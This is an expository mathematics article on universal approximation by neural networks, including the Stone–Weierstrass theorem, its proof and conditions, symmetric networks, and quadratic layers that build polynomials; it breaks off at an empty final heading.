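# Universal approximation by neural networks through polynomials and the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, and what it does not guarantee

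## What a universal approximation theorem says

A universal approximation theorem is a mathematical result about which functions can be approximated by neural networks, the formulas at the core of most current artificial intelligence. The best-known version concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Such a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, provided that the inputs stay inside a closed and bounded set and the network can have as many units as it needs. The first general proofs appeared in 1989. The theorem does not show that neural networks can learn anything, although people often cite it as the reason they can.

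### Networks as formulas

A neural network is a formula with adjustable numbers. It takes a list x of n real numbers as input and, in the simplest case, returns a single number. For example, the input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output might be a score for how likely the photograph is to show a cat.

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. Each unit computes σ(w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the inputs x weighted by w, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a fixed function of one variable called the activation function. One common activation function is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which increases smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as t grows.

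A one-hidden-layer network runs m units side by side on the same input and returns a weighted sum of their outputs:

N(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The number m is the width of the network. Each unit has n input weights, one bias and one output weight, so the formula has m(n + 2) adjustable numbers. For example, a network with ten units and three inputs has 50. Training adjusts these numbers, and people often call all of them "weights", including the biases (Petersen and Zech 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). Authors count layers differently. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the formula above a depth-two network, while Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, call it a 1-layer network.

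For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which has one input and two units, computes the absolute value of x. At x = 3 the units return 3 and 0, and at x = −3 they return 0 and 3. The bend at zero comes from the activation function. If σ returned its input unchanged, N(x) would be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so with one input its graph would be a straight line however many units the network had.

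### Continuous functions, compact sets and polynomials

A function is continuous if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough. For example, x² is continuous, but the function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x is not, because it jumps at zero.

A set of inputs, each a list of real numbers, is compact if it is bounded, meaning that it fits inside some box, and closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary. The interval 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 is compact. The same interval without its endpoints is not compact because it is not closed, and the whole number line is not compact because it is unbounded.

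A monomial is a product of powers of the inputs, such as x²y, and its degree is the sum of the exponents, here 3. The constant 1 counts as a monomial of degree 0. A polynomial is a weighted sum of finitely many monomials, such as 4x²y − x + 7, and its degree is the highest degree among them.

Uniform approximation measures how close two functions are by the largest gap between them anywhere on the input set. For example, the line x − 1/8 approximates x² on the unit interval with a uniform error of 1/8. The line is 1/8 too low at x = 0 and x = 1 and 1/8 too high at x = 1/2, and the gap is no wider anywhere else. No other straight line does better, because it would have to pass above x − 1/8 at both ends and below it in the middle, which no straight line can do.

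A family of functions is dense on a compact set if its members can uniformly approximate every continuous function on the set to any accuracy. Fractions are dense in the real numbers in the same sense. For example, √2 is not a fraction, but the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get as close to it as one likes. Polynomials are dense on the unit interval, but straight lines are not, since every line differs from x² by at least 1/8 somewhere on the interval. A universal approximation theorem is the claim that networks of a given kind are dense too.

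### The statement and the order of its quantifiers

Fix an activation function σ that is continuous and not a polynomial, a condition that goes back to Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. Then the theorem reads:

> For every compact set K of inputs, every continuous function f on K and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a width m and weights such that |N(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.

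The order of the phrases in this statement matters most. The set, the target function and the tolerance are fixed first, and the width and weights are then chosen, possibly depending on all three. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) states an early version of the theorem with the proviso that there is no constraint on the number of units or the size of the weights.

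Take x² on the unit interval as the target, with ReLU units and a tolerance of 1/10. The two-unit network

N(x) = ½·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − ½)

meets the target exactly at 0, 1/2 and 1 and runs straight in between. Its error is largest at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4, where it is 1/16, so the network passes. Now tighten the tolerance to 1/100. This network fails, and so does every other network with two ReLU units. Each unit puts at most one bend into the graph, so two units give at most three straight pieces, and one of those pieces must cover at least a third of the interval. The argument about straight lines, repeated on a stretch of length L, gives an error of at least L²/8, which for a third of the interval is 1/72. More units solve the problem. With m equal pieces, which take m units, the error is 1/(4m²), and six units bring it down to 1/144. But some smaller tolerance will defeat all six-unit networks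 in their turn. Even for this one target, no single width serves every tolerance.

Reversing the order of the phrases gives the false claim that there exists a network which approximates every function. A network with fixed weights returns only one number at any given input, so it cannot approximate both of the constant functions 0 and 1 with error below 1/2.

Petersen and Zech give an exception to the rule that the width has to grow. They construct a continuous activation function with which a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one variable to any accuracy. They list all polynomials with rational coefficients and place each on its own interval of the number line. The weight and bias, which still depend on the target and the tolerance, then only have to map the input to the interval containing a suitable polynomial.

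The restriction to compact sets is also necessary. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, gives an example on the interval (−1, 1) with zero removed. The function that equals 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x is continuous on this set, because the only point where it could jump is missing. A network with a continuous activation function is continuous at zero, so it returns almost the same value on both sides and is wrong by about 1/2 or more on at least one of them. Approximation can also fail on unbounded sets. The graph of a ReLU network of one variable is a straight line once x is large enough, so its error in approximating x² grows without bound. The theorem does not constrain a network outside K. The two-unit network above is never off by more than 1/16 on the unit interval, but at x = 10 it returns 14.5, where the target is 100.

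### Approximation is weaker than exact representation

The theorem guarantees only that the error can be made as small as one likes. Cybenko writes that exact representation by sums of this kind "is asking for too much". Two ReLU units represent the absolute value exactly, but no finite number of them represents x² exactly, even on the unit interval, because the graph of a ReLU network of one variable consists of finitely many straight pieces and the graph of x² is curved.

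In 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of several variables can be represented exactly using a fixed, finite number of one-variable functions and additions. Advocates of neural networks often cited this theorem in the 1980s. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White objected in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (1989) that it does not describe the networks people use. Kolmogorov's construction needs a different, unknown one-variable function for each target function. In practice, engineers choose the activation function in advance, with little regard for the target, and add units until the network is accurate enough. A universal approximation theorem fits that practice but allows a small error.

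### Largest error and average error

Uniform error is a strict standard, and much of machine learning uses a looser one, the average error over the inputs. The two can disagree completely. Let the target be the function that equals 0 on the whole unit interval, and let the approximation be the network

2000·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 4000·ReLU(x − 0.5005) + 2000·ReLU(x − 0.501)

This network returns 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.5005, falls back to 0 by x = 0.501 and stays there. Its average error against the zero function is the area of the spike, 0.0005, which looks like near-perfect agreement. Its largest error is 1, the same as for a network that returns 1 everywhere. Making the spike a thousand times narrower would divide the average error by a thousand but leave the largest error at 1.

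Hornik recommends the uniform distance when a network has to perform well on all inputs, and an average distance when inputs are random and average performance matters. The average depends on how often each input occurs. If inputs between 0.5 and 0.501 never occur, the spike has no effect on the average error, but if they occur all the time, it makes the average error large. Zhao points out that a function can therefore approximate a target well on average while behaving badly in regions of negligible probability. A small uniform error on K rules this out within K because it bounds the error at every input, which also keeps the average error small however often each input occurs.

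The looser standard has the advantage of admitting targets with jumps. Suppose the target is 0 below x = 1/2 and 1 from there on. Any continuous function is wrong by about 1/2 or more somewhere near the jump, so a network with a continuous activation function cannot approximate this target uniformly. But a network that rises steeply from 0 to 1 just before x = 1/2 has a small average error, which shrinks as the rise gets steeper. Petersen and Zech state the corresponding theorem for average error, which does not require the target to be continuous. Such targets are common because classification requires the answer to jump at the border between categories. Cybenko proved that a one-hidden-layer network can make the total volume of misclassified inputs as small as one likes, though a continuous network will always get some points wrong.

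### A short chronology

In 1885 Karl Weierstrass proved that polynomials are dense among the continuous functions on a closed, bounded interval. In the twentieth century Marshall Stone extended the result to any compact set and to any algebra of functions (a family closed under addition, multiplication by constants and multiplication of its members) that meets a few simple conditions. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks without a hidden layer can represent only a narrow class of functions, and for some twenty years it was unclear how much a hidden layer would add. In 1989 Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi each proved density for one-hidden-layer networks with continuous activation functions that level off at 0 on one side and at 1 on the other. The same year, Hornik and colleagues used Stone's theorem to prove it for every activation function that rises from 0 to 1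 without ever falling, even if it has jumps. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that the three proofs use quite different techniques. In 1991 Hornik showed that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation function works, S-shaped or not. Two years later Leshno and colleagues proved that, among continuous activation functions, exactly the nonpolynomial ones work.

All of these results concern expressivity, meaning which functions a network can represent or approximate for some choice of weights. They leave open how many units a given accuracy takes, and Cybenko suspected that the number would be astronomical for the overwhelming majority of problems. They also leave open learnability, meaning whether training can find suitable weights from a feasible number of examples in a feasible time, and how the trained network behaves on inputs unlike those examples.

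## The Stone–Weierstrass theorem and its conditions

Weierstrass's theorem states that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on every closed, bounded interval, and it has a short proof using coin tosses. Stone's theorem extends the result to any family of functions that meets a few conditions. Showing that a family of neural networks meets those conditions proves a universal approximation theorem for it.

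### Weierstrass's theorem

Weierstrass was 70 when he published the theorem in 1885. The result is striking because continuous functions can be very rough, while polynomials are about as smooth as functions get. By 1861 Weierstrass was lecturing on a continuous function whose graph has no tangent at any point, and Pinkus points out in *Weierstrass and Approximation Theory* that the theorem applies even to that function.

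For any n + 1 points on the graph of a continuous function f, there is a polynomial of degree at most n that passes through them, but these polynomials need not converge uniformly to f as n grows. Pinkus recounts Faber's 1914 proof that, whichever points one fixes in advance for each n, uniform convergence fails for some continuous function.

### Bernstein's proof with coin tosses

In 1912 Sergei Bernstein found a formula that uses the values of f at equally spaced points but does not force the polynomial through them. For a function f on the unit interval, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n is

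Bₙ(x) = the sum over k = 0, 1, …, n of f(k/n) · C(n, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Any other interval reduces to this one by shifting and rescaling x.

To see where the formula comes from, take a coin that lands heads with probability x and toss it n times. The probability of exactly k heads is C(n, k)xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Suppose that a game pays f(k/n), the value of f at the fraction of tosses that came up heads. Then Bₙ(x) is the average payout. With two tosses, for example, the average payout is

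B₂(x) = f(0)(1 − x)² + f(½)·2x(1 − x) + f(1)x²

After many tosses, the fraction of heads is probably close to x. Since f is continuous, the payout is then close to f(x). Runs where the fraction is far from x become rare as n grows, so the average payout is also close to f(x).

UCLA's *Stone-Weierstrass Theorem* (2023), a set of lecture notes, turns this into a bound. Choose δ so that f changes by less than ε between any two inputs less than δ apart. A continuous function on a closed, bounded interval always has such a δ that works everywhere at once. The runs in which the fraction of heads lands within δ of x then contribute less than ε to the error. In the other runs the payout differs from f(x) by at most 2M, where M is the largest value of |f|. The fraction of heads has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of landing δ or more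 from the mean is at most the variance divided by δ², here 1/(4nδ²). Therefore

|Bₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε + M/(2nδ²)

The last term shrinks to zero as n grows. Since the bound does not depend on x, the approximation is uniform, which proves Weierstrass's theorem.

The Bernstein formula works for every continuous function, but it converges slowly. For f(x) = x² the error is exactly x(1 − x)/n, which is largest at x = ½, where it is 1/(4n). The Bernstein polynomial of degree 25 is therefore off by 1/100 there, even though x² is a polynomial of degree 2. Convergence is slower still when the target has a corner. For |x − ½|, the polynomial of degree 100 has an error of about 0.04 at the corner.

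### Stone's theorem

Stone published his generalization in 1937 and a simpler proof in 1948. The theorem concerns algebras, which are families of functions closed under sums, constant multiples and products.

Let A be an algebra of continuous real-valued functions on a compact set K. Suppose that A separates points, meaning that for any two different points of K, some function in A takes different values at them. Suppose also that A vanishes nowhere, meaning that for each point of K, some function in A is not zero there. Then A is dense in the space of continuous real-valued functions on K.

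Many textbooks instead use the condition that A contains the constant function 1, which is stronger than vanishing nowhere but usually easier to check. Bowdoin's *The Stone-Weierstrass Theorem*, a page of notes for a machine learning course, presents Stone's insight as using a little algebra to answer a question in analysis.

Both conditions are necessary for an algebra A to be dense, so Pinkus (2004), in *Density Methods and Results in Approximation Theory*, states the theorem as an "if and only if". Suppose every function in A takes the same value at x as at y, and choose a continuous target that equals 1 at x and 0 at y. Every function in A then differs from the target by at least ½ at one of the two points. If instead every function in A is zero at x, each differs from the constant function 1 by at least 1 there.

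Blum-Smith, Brugman and colleagues (2025) summarize the theorem in their title, *If you can distinguish, you can express*. If the functions in a set S together distinguish every pair of points, then sums and products of those functions and constants approximate every continuous function.

### The proof

Let Ā be the set of all functions that members of A approximate uniformly to any accuracy. We want to show that Ā contains every continuous function on K. Like A, Ā is an algebra. If u is close to f and v is close to g, then u + v is close to f + g, and uv is close to fg because uv − fg = u(v − g) + g(u − f) and continuous functions on a compact set are bounded.

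**Approximating the absolute value.** Start from p₀(x) = 0 and repeat the rule

pₙ₊₁(x) = pₙ(x) + ½(x² − pₙ(x)²)

The first results are p₁(x) = x²/2 and p₂(x) = x² − x⁴/8. For x between −1 and 1 these polynomials rise towards |x|. To see this, call the remaining gap eₙ = |x| − pₙ(x). Substituting into the rule gives

eₙ₊₁ = eₙ · (1 − ½(|x| + pₙ(x)))

The gap starts at |x|, and each step multiplies it by a number between 0 and 1 − |x|/2. After n steps it is at most |x|(1 − |x|/2)ⁿ, which is less than 2/(n + 1) for every x in the interval, so the approximation is uniform.

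Pinkus credits a version of this recursion to the group of mathematicians who published as Bourbaki. He also describes Henri Lebesgue's 1898 proof of Weierstrass's theorem, which reduces the problem to approximating |x| by polynomials. Lebesgue first approximated the target function by a graph of connected straight segments, which can always be written as a straight line plus a weighted sum of shifted copies of |x|. One-hidden-layer ReLU networks with one input produce the same graphs, because ReLU(x) = ½(x + |x|).

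Let f be in Ā, and let c > 0 be an upper bound for |f| on K. The function c·pₙ(f/c) is a weighted sum of powers of f, so it belongs to Ā, and it lies within 2c/(n + 1) of |f|. Hence |f| belongs to Ā. The argument works even if A does not contain the constant functions, because pₙ has no constant term.

At each point, the larger of f and g is ½(f + g + |f − g|), and the smaller is ½(f + g − |f − g|). For example, the values 3 and 7 give ½(10 + 4) = 7 and ½(10 − 4) = 3. So if f and g are in Ā, their maximum and minimum are too, and the same holds for any finite number of functions.

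**Matching the target at two points.** Let f be the target, and let x and y be two different points of K. Choose a function a in A with a(x) ≠ a(y), and a function b in A with b(x) ≠ 0. The function

u(z) = b(z)(a(z) − a(y))

is b times a, minus a constant multiple of b, so it belongs to A. It is zero at y and nonzero at x. The same construction with x and y exchanged gives a function v in A that is zero at x and nonzero at y. Then

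h(z) = (f(x)/u(x))·u(z) + (f(y)/v(y))·v(z)

belongs to A and equals f at both x and y. This step uses separation, vanishing nowhere and closure under multiplication. For polynomials of one variable we can take a(z) = z and b(z) = 1, and then h is the straight line through two points of the graph of f. Everywhere else h may be far from f.

Patching the pieces together relies on a property of compact sets. If we surround every point of K with a ball, however small, finitely many of those balls cover K. The set 0 < x ≤ 1, which is not closed, lacks this property. If we give each x the interval from x/2 to 3x/2, any finite number of these intervals leaves out points close to zero.

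Given a tolerance ε and a point x, for each y in K we have a function h that equals f at x and at y. By continuity, h stays above f − ε on some ball around y. Finitely many such balls cover K, so the maximum gₓ of the corresponding functions h is above f − ε on all of K. It still equals f at x.

The function gₓ may be much larger than f away from x, but near x it is below f + ε, again by continuity. So we surround each x with a ball on which gₓ < f + ε, choose finitely many balls that cover K, and take the minimum of the corresponding gₓ. This minimum is below f + ε everywhere on K, and above f − ε because each gₓ is. It belongs to Ā, so some member of A comes within 2ε of f. Since ε was arbitrary, A is dense. Stone credited this double use of compactness to Shizuo Kakutani, who had received suggestions from Claude Chevalley.

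Bernstein's proof gives an explicit polynomial and an error bound, whereas this proof shows only that a suitable member of A exists and gives no limit on how many pieces the patching takes.

### Checking the conditions

Polynomials in several variables satisfy the theorem's conditions. Sums, products and constant multiples of polynomials are polynomials. Polynomials separate points because two different points differ in at least one coordinate, and that coordinate is itself a polynomial. The constant polynomial 1 is never zero. Polynomials in n variables are therefore dense on every compact set of inputs with n coordinates. According to Pinkus, Émile Picard was the first to publish this result, in 1891, and a proof by Weierstrass appeared in his collected works in 1903. Any kind of network that can produce every polynomial is therefore dense too.

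Some networks meet Stone's conditions directly, without going through polynomials. Nguyen, Lloyd-Jones and McLachlan (2016), in *A Universal Approximation Theorem for Mixture of Experts Models*, study networks that average several simple models, called experts, with weights that depend on the input. In the simplest case each expert always returns the same number γᵢ, and the network computes

η(x) = γ₁π₁(x) + … + γ_gπ_g(x), where πᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / (exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(s_g(x)))

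Each sᵢ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. With one expert the weight is always 1, so the family contains the constants. With two experts, the network can give different outputs at any two points if s₁ − s₂ takes different values at them. The family is closed under multiplication because exp(s)·exp(t) = exp(s + t). The product and the sum of a network with g experts and one with m experts are both networks of the same kind with gm experts. By Stone's theorem, the family is therefore dense in the continuous functions on every compact set.

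One-hidden-layer ReLU networks do not pass this check because they are not closed under multiplication. Such a network can represent x exactly on any interval, but not x². These networks are still dense, but proving it takes an additional argument.

### What goes wrong without each condition

Even polynomials, which are weighted sums of 1, x², x⁴ and so on, show why the theorem requires the algebra to separate points. They form an algebra that contains the constants, but each of them takes the same value at x as at −x. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function f(x) = x equals −1 at one end and 1 at the other, so every even polynomial differs from it by at least 1 at one of the ends.

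The same family is dense on the unit interval, because x² takes different values at any two different points there. For example, the polynomials pₙ from the proof contain only even powers and converge to |x|, which equals x on the unit interval. So whether a family separates points depends on the set of inputs as well as on the family.

**Vanishing nowhere.** Polynomials without a constant term form an algebra, and they separate points because x is among them, but they are all zero at x = 0. Math3ma's *Stone Weierstrass Theorem*, a blog post with a counterexample for each of several conditions, takes x + 3 on the unit interval as the target. Every polynomial without a constant term differs from this target by 3 at x = 0. The UCLA notes prove that an algebra that separates points but vanishes at one point can still approximate every continuous function that is zero there.

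Moving the interval away from zero removes the problem. On the interval from 1 to 2, the polynomial

1 − (1 − 2x/3)ⁿ

has no constant term, since it is zero at x = 0. For x between 1 and 2 the bracket lies between −1/3 and 1/3, so the polynomial is within 1/3ⁿ of the constant 1. At n = 2 it is 4x/3 − 4x²/9, and its error is 1/9.

**Compactness.** No polynomial stays close to eˣ on the whole number line. As x goes to minus infinity, eˣ tends to zero, while every nonconstant polynomial goes to plus or minus infinity. Constants fail too, because eˣ grows without bound as x increases. On a bounded interval, polynomials can stay close to eˣ. For example, 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + x⁴/24 is within 0.01 of eˣ for all x between −1 and 1. At x = 10, however, this polynomial equals about 644, while e¹⁰ is about 22,026.

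**Closure under multiplication.** Straight lines ax + b separate points and include the constants, but they are not dense in the continuous functions on the unit interval. Answering a question Bernstein had raised, Müntz proved in 1914 that weighted sums of 1 and the powers x^p₁, x^p₂, …, with positive increasing exponents, are dense there exactly when 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … is infinite. For the exponents 1, 4, 9, 16, …, the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, so the weighted sums are not dense, although they separate points and include the constants. The missing condition is closure under multiplication, since the family contains x but not x·x = x².

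Closure under multiplication is not necessary for density. By Müntz's theorem, the linear combinations of 1 and the powers xᵖ with p prime are dense in C[0,1], because the sum of the reciprocals of the primes is infinite. They do not form an algebra, because x²·x² = x⁴ and 4 is not prime.

### Complex-valued functions

A complex number z = x + iy has a conjugate z̄ = x − iy. Polynomials in z with complex coefficients form an algebra, contain the constants and separate points. But they are not dense in the continuous functions on the unit circle |z| = 1, because they cannot approximate z̄ there.

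Integrating both functions once round the circle shows this. With z = e^(iθ), dz = iz dθ, so for k ≥ 0 the integral of zᵏ is i times the integral of e^(i(k+1)θ) from 0 to 2π. This is zero because the positive and negative contributions cancel over whole turns, so every polynomial in z integrates to zero. On the circle z̄z = 1, so z̄ dz = i dθ, and the integral of z̄ is 2πi. If a polynomial were within ε of z̄ all round the circle, whose length is 2π, the two integrals would differ by at most 2πε. They differ by 2π, so ε is at least 1. The zero polynomial has an error of exactly 1, so no polynomial in z approximates z̄ better than 0 does.

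For complex-valued functions, the theorem also requires the family to contain the conjugate of each of its members. The real part ½(f + f̄) and the imaginary part (f − f̄)/(2i) then belong to the family. These real-valued functions form an algebra that meets the conditions of the real theorem, so they approximate the real and imaginary parts of any continuous target. Without the extra condition, the proof of the real theorem fails at its first step, because |z|² = z·z̄ and we cannot build |z| from powers of z alone.

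This affects neural networks with complex inputs and weights. In *Qualitative Neural Network Approximation over R and C*, Park and Wojtowytsch (2022) study one-hidden-layer networks whose activation function is a power series in z that converges everywhere and is not a polynomial. They prove that these networks can approximate the same functions as polynomials in z. For instance, by the same integral argument, the networks cannot approximate 1/z on a ring-shaped region around zero. Park and Wojtowytsch note that this restriction can help when the solution of a scientific problem is known to be complex-differentiable, because the network has that property built in.

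### Networks that ignore a symmetry

Engineers often design a network to be invariant, meaning that certain changes to the input leave its output unchanged. For example, a network that processes a set of measurements may have to give the same answer whatever order they arrive in. Such a network always gives the same output for (1, 3) and (3, 1), so invariant networks violate the separation condition by design.

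Stone's theorem still applies if we merge inputs whenever every function in the family takes equal values at them. Even polynomials, for example, take equal values at x and −x, and merging these points turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1]. Even polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on [0, 1], so they can approximate every continuous even function on [−1, 1].

The same idea works for unordered pairs of numbers a and b. The sums a + b and a² + b² do not depend on the order. Together they determine the product, since ab = ½((a + b)² − (a² + b²)), and the sum and product determine the pair up to order. Polynomials in these two sums therefore separate unordered pairs, and by Stone's theorem they approximate every continuous function that does not depend on order, such as the larger of a and b. Polynomials in a + b alone would not be enough, because (1, 3) and (2, 2) are different unordered pairs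 with the same sum. *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2020) applies an extension of Stone's theorem to PointNet, a network that adds up features of the items in a list, and proves that it can approximate every continuous function that does not depend on their order.

Separation alone is not enough, because a family of networks may not be an algebra. Consider the functions F(a, b) = φ(a) + φ(b), where φ is any continuous function. The choices φ(t) = t and φ(t) = t² give the two sums above, so the family separates unordered pairs. But every F satisfies F(0, 0) + F(1, 1) = F(0, 1) + F(1, 0). For the product ab, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so every F differs from ab by at least ¼ at one of these four inputs. *On Universality Classes of Equivariant Networks* (2025) finds the same effect in shallow symmetric networks, some of which separate exactly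 the same inputs yet approximate different sets of functions.

There are two ways around this. *Universal Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2019) enlarges the family with products until it is an algebra. The other way is to add a readout, an ordinary network applied to the invariant features at the end. Continuous functions of finitely many invariant features form an algebra, because the product of two of them is a continuous function of all the features involved. So Stone's theorem applies to them, and the readout can approximate whichever continuous function is needed. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) follows this two-step route. In *On Universality of Deep Equivariant Networks*, Pacini, Petrache and colleagues (2025) prove that adding a fully connected readout to any of a broad class of invariant networks makes it possible to approximate every continuous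 function that respects the network's own separation relation, which is the set of input pairs to which it always gives equal outputs.

A readout cannot recover a distinction that the earlier layers have lost. Graph neural networks, for example, take a graph (a set of nodes with links between some of them) as input, and their output should not depend on how we number the nodes. In a common design, every node has a list of numbers. Each layer uses the same formula for every node to compute a new list from the node's current list and the sum of its neighbours' lists. Finally, the network adds up all the nodes' lists and applies a readout to the total.

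These networks cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from a graph made of two separate triangles if every node starts with the number 1. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, so all twelve nodes carry the same list after every layer. The final sums, and therefore the outputs, are equal for every choice of weights, width and depth. The first graph has 0 triangles and the second has 2, so any such network gets the number of triangles wrong by at least 1 on one of them. More generally, as Pacini and colleagues note, these networks can separate the same graphs as the Weisfeiler–Leman test, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and the labels of its neighbours.

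## Building every monomial, layer by layer

By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a class of networks that can compute every polynomial can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a compact set. The most direct way to compute polynomials is to let each layer multiply pairs of its inputs. The maximum degree then doubles with each layer, so by induction, networks with enough layers can compute any monomial.

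### Quadratic layers

An ordinary layer takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies an activation function to each sum. A quadratic layer drops the activation function and adds products. Its kth output is

yₖ = (sum over i of wₖᵢxᵢ) + (sum over i ≤ j of vₖᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The w's and v's are weights, and one of the inputs is always the constant 1. The condition i ≤ j counts each pair of inputs once and allows i = j, so the layer can also square its inputs. With inputs 1, x and y, for example, a single output can be any polynomial of the form a + bx + cy + dx² + exy + fy².

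### The induction on degree

The claim is that L quadratic layers in a row, with enough units, can output every monomial of degree up to 2ᴸ.

The base case is the network before its first layer, when it holds the constant 1 and the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. These are exactly the monomials of degree at most 1.

For the inductive step, suppose that a layer holds every monomial of degree up to k. We can write any monomial of degree up to 2k as a string of letters and cut the string after the kth letter. For example, with k = 4, x³y⁴ is xxxyyyy, which splits into xxxy and yyy, so x³y⁴ = x³y · y³. If the string has k letters or fewer, the second factor is the constant 1. Neither factor has degree above k, so the layer holds both, and one unit in the next layer can multiply them by putting weight 1 on their product and 0 on everything else. With one unit for each monomial, the next layer holds every monomial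 of degree up to 2k.

The maximum degree therefore doubles with each layer, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. A polynomial is a weighted sum of monomials, so a final weighted sum gives any polynomial of degree up to 2ᴸ. The last quadratic layer can compute this sum itself, because its outputs are already weighted sums of products.

The Stone–Weierstrass theorem completes the proof. For any continuous target f on a compact set and any tolerance ε > 0, it gives a polynomial p that stays within ε of f. If p has degree m, a network with L quadratic layers can compute it exactly whenever 2ᴸ ≥ m, so the only error comes from replacing f by p. For example, seven quadratic layers can compute any Bernstein polynomial of degree 100, since 2⁷ = 128.

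In *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks* (2026), Peri, Carletti and colleagues prove universality for quadratic layers by this induction. They give the degree as 2ᴺ⁻¹ for N layers because they count the input as a layer.

A shorter proof avoids monomials. Two quadratic networks can run side by side if the shallower one is padded with layers that pass their inputs on unchanged. One more layer can then add or multiply their outputs, so the functions that quadratic networks compute form an algebra. This algebra contains the constants and the coordinate functions, which separate points, so Stone's theorem applies directly. The induction takes longer but gives the weights explicitly and shows that about log₂ m layers are enough for degree m.

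Depth is also necessary. Each quadratic layer at most doubles the degree, so L layers compute only polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ, regardless of width. For example, one quadratic layer cannot approximate x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 with a maximum error below 1/4, however many units it has. The line 3x/4 differs from x³ by exactly 1/4 at x = −1, −½, ½ and 1, with alternating sign. If some polynomial q of degree at most 2 stayed closer than 1/4 to x³ everywhere on the interval, then q(x) − 3x/4 would also alternate in sign at these four points, and so would have at least three zeros. This is impossible for a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 2. By contrast, a one-hidden-layer network with a continuous, nonpolynomial activation function can meet any tolerance by adding units alone.

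### A polynomial that two layers compute exactly

Take the polynomial

f(x, y) = x⁴ + y⁴ + 2x²y² − 2x²

The graph of f(x, y) = x⁴ + 2x²y² + y⁴ − 2x² has two valleys, with their lowest points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where f = −1. The first three terms are the square of x² + y², so f(x, y) = (x² + y²)² − 2x².

The first quadratic layer needs two units, u = x² and v = y². The second needs one output,

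u² + v² + 2uv − 2u

which equals f(x, y) for every x and y. At (1, 1), for instance, u = v = 1 and the output is 1 + 1 + 2 − 2 = 2, and the original formula also gives 2. The network has six nonzero weights: one for each square in the first layer, and 1, 1, 2 and −2 in the second.

The weights are not unique. We could instead use s = x² + y² and u = x² as the middle units, and the output would be s² − 2u.

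### Counting the monomials

The number of monomials of degree at most m in n variables is the binomial coefficient C(n + m, n). To see why, write a row of m stars and n bars. The stars before the first bar are the power of the first variable, those between the first and second bars are the power of the second variable, and so on. The stars after the last bar are left over. With m = 4, for example, x²y becomes

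★ ★ | ★ | ★

Rows and monomials correspond one to one, so we only need to count the ways to place n bars among n + m positions.

For two variables and degree up to 4, there are C(6, 2) = 15 monomials: one of degree 0, two of degree 1, three of degree 2, four of degree 3 and five of degree 4. The proof's network holds six monomials after its first layer (1, x, y, x², xy and y²), and its second layer can produce all 15. The worked polynomial needed only two of those six, x² and y². So the construction gives an upper limit on the number of units needed, and a particular target may need far fewer. The limit becomes enormous for inputs as large as images.

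The construction also has more weights than it needs. Six numbers form 21 pairs, but their products give only 15 different monomials. For example, x²·y² and xy·xy both equal x²y², so a network can obtain that monomial from either product or a weighted mixture of the two.

### Products from squares

Networks do not need special multiplying units if their activation function can square. For any two numbers u and v,

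uv = ½(u + v)² − ½u² − ½v²

so three squares and a weighted sum replace one product. Szegedy (2026), in *Holographic Functions and Neural Networks*, uses this identity for inputs between 0 and 1. Szegedy's activation function first clips its input to that range and then squares it, which keeps both its slope and its output bounded. Each multiplication takes four units. With u = 0.6 and v = 0.2, the three squares are 0.4² = 0.16, 0.36 and 0.04, and the fourth unit computes 2 × 0.16 − 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.12.

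Building a monomial of degree d ≥ 2 by multiplying in one variable at a time takes at most 4(d − 1) units. Szegedy's bound for any polynomial of degree at most D in n inputs is 1 + 4(D − 1)·C(n + D, D) units. This is 181 units for two inputs and degree 4, because the argument computes each monomial separately instead of reusing one to build another.

*Uniform Approximation with Quadratic Neural Networks* (2022) uses fewer layers. Its activation function, ReQU, squares positive inputs and returns zero for negative ones, so t² = ReQU(t) + ReQU(−t). To multiply d numbers, the construction multiplies them in pairs, then multiplies the results in pairs, and so on. This takes log₂ d hidden layers, rounded up, with at most 4d units in each. Repeated squaring gives high powers. For example, three squarings give x², x⁴ and x⁸, and x¹³ = x⁸·x⁴·x.

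Squaring networks have the same ambiguity as quadratic layers. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives two networks, each with two squaring layers, that compute the same pair of polynomials, (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². One network starts by squaring x and y, and the other starts by squaring x + y and x − y. Reordering or rescaling the units cannot turn one network into the other.

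### Why a constant must be available

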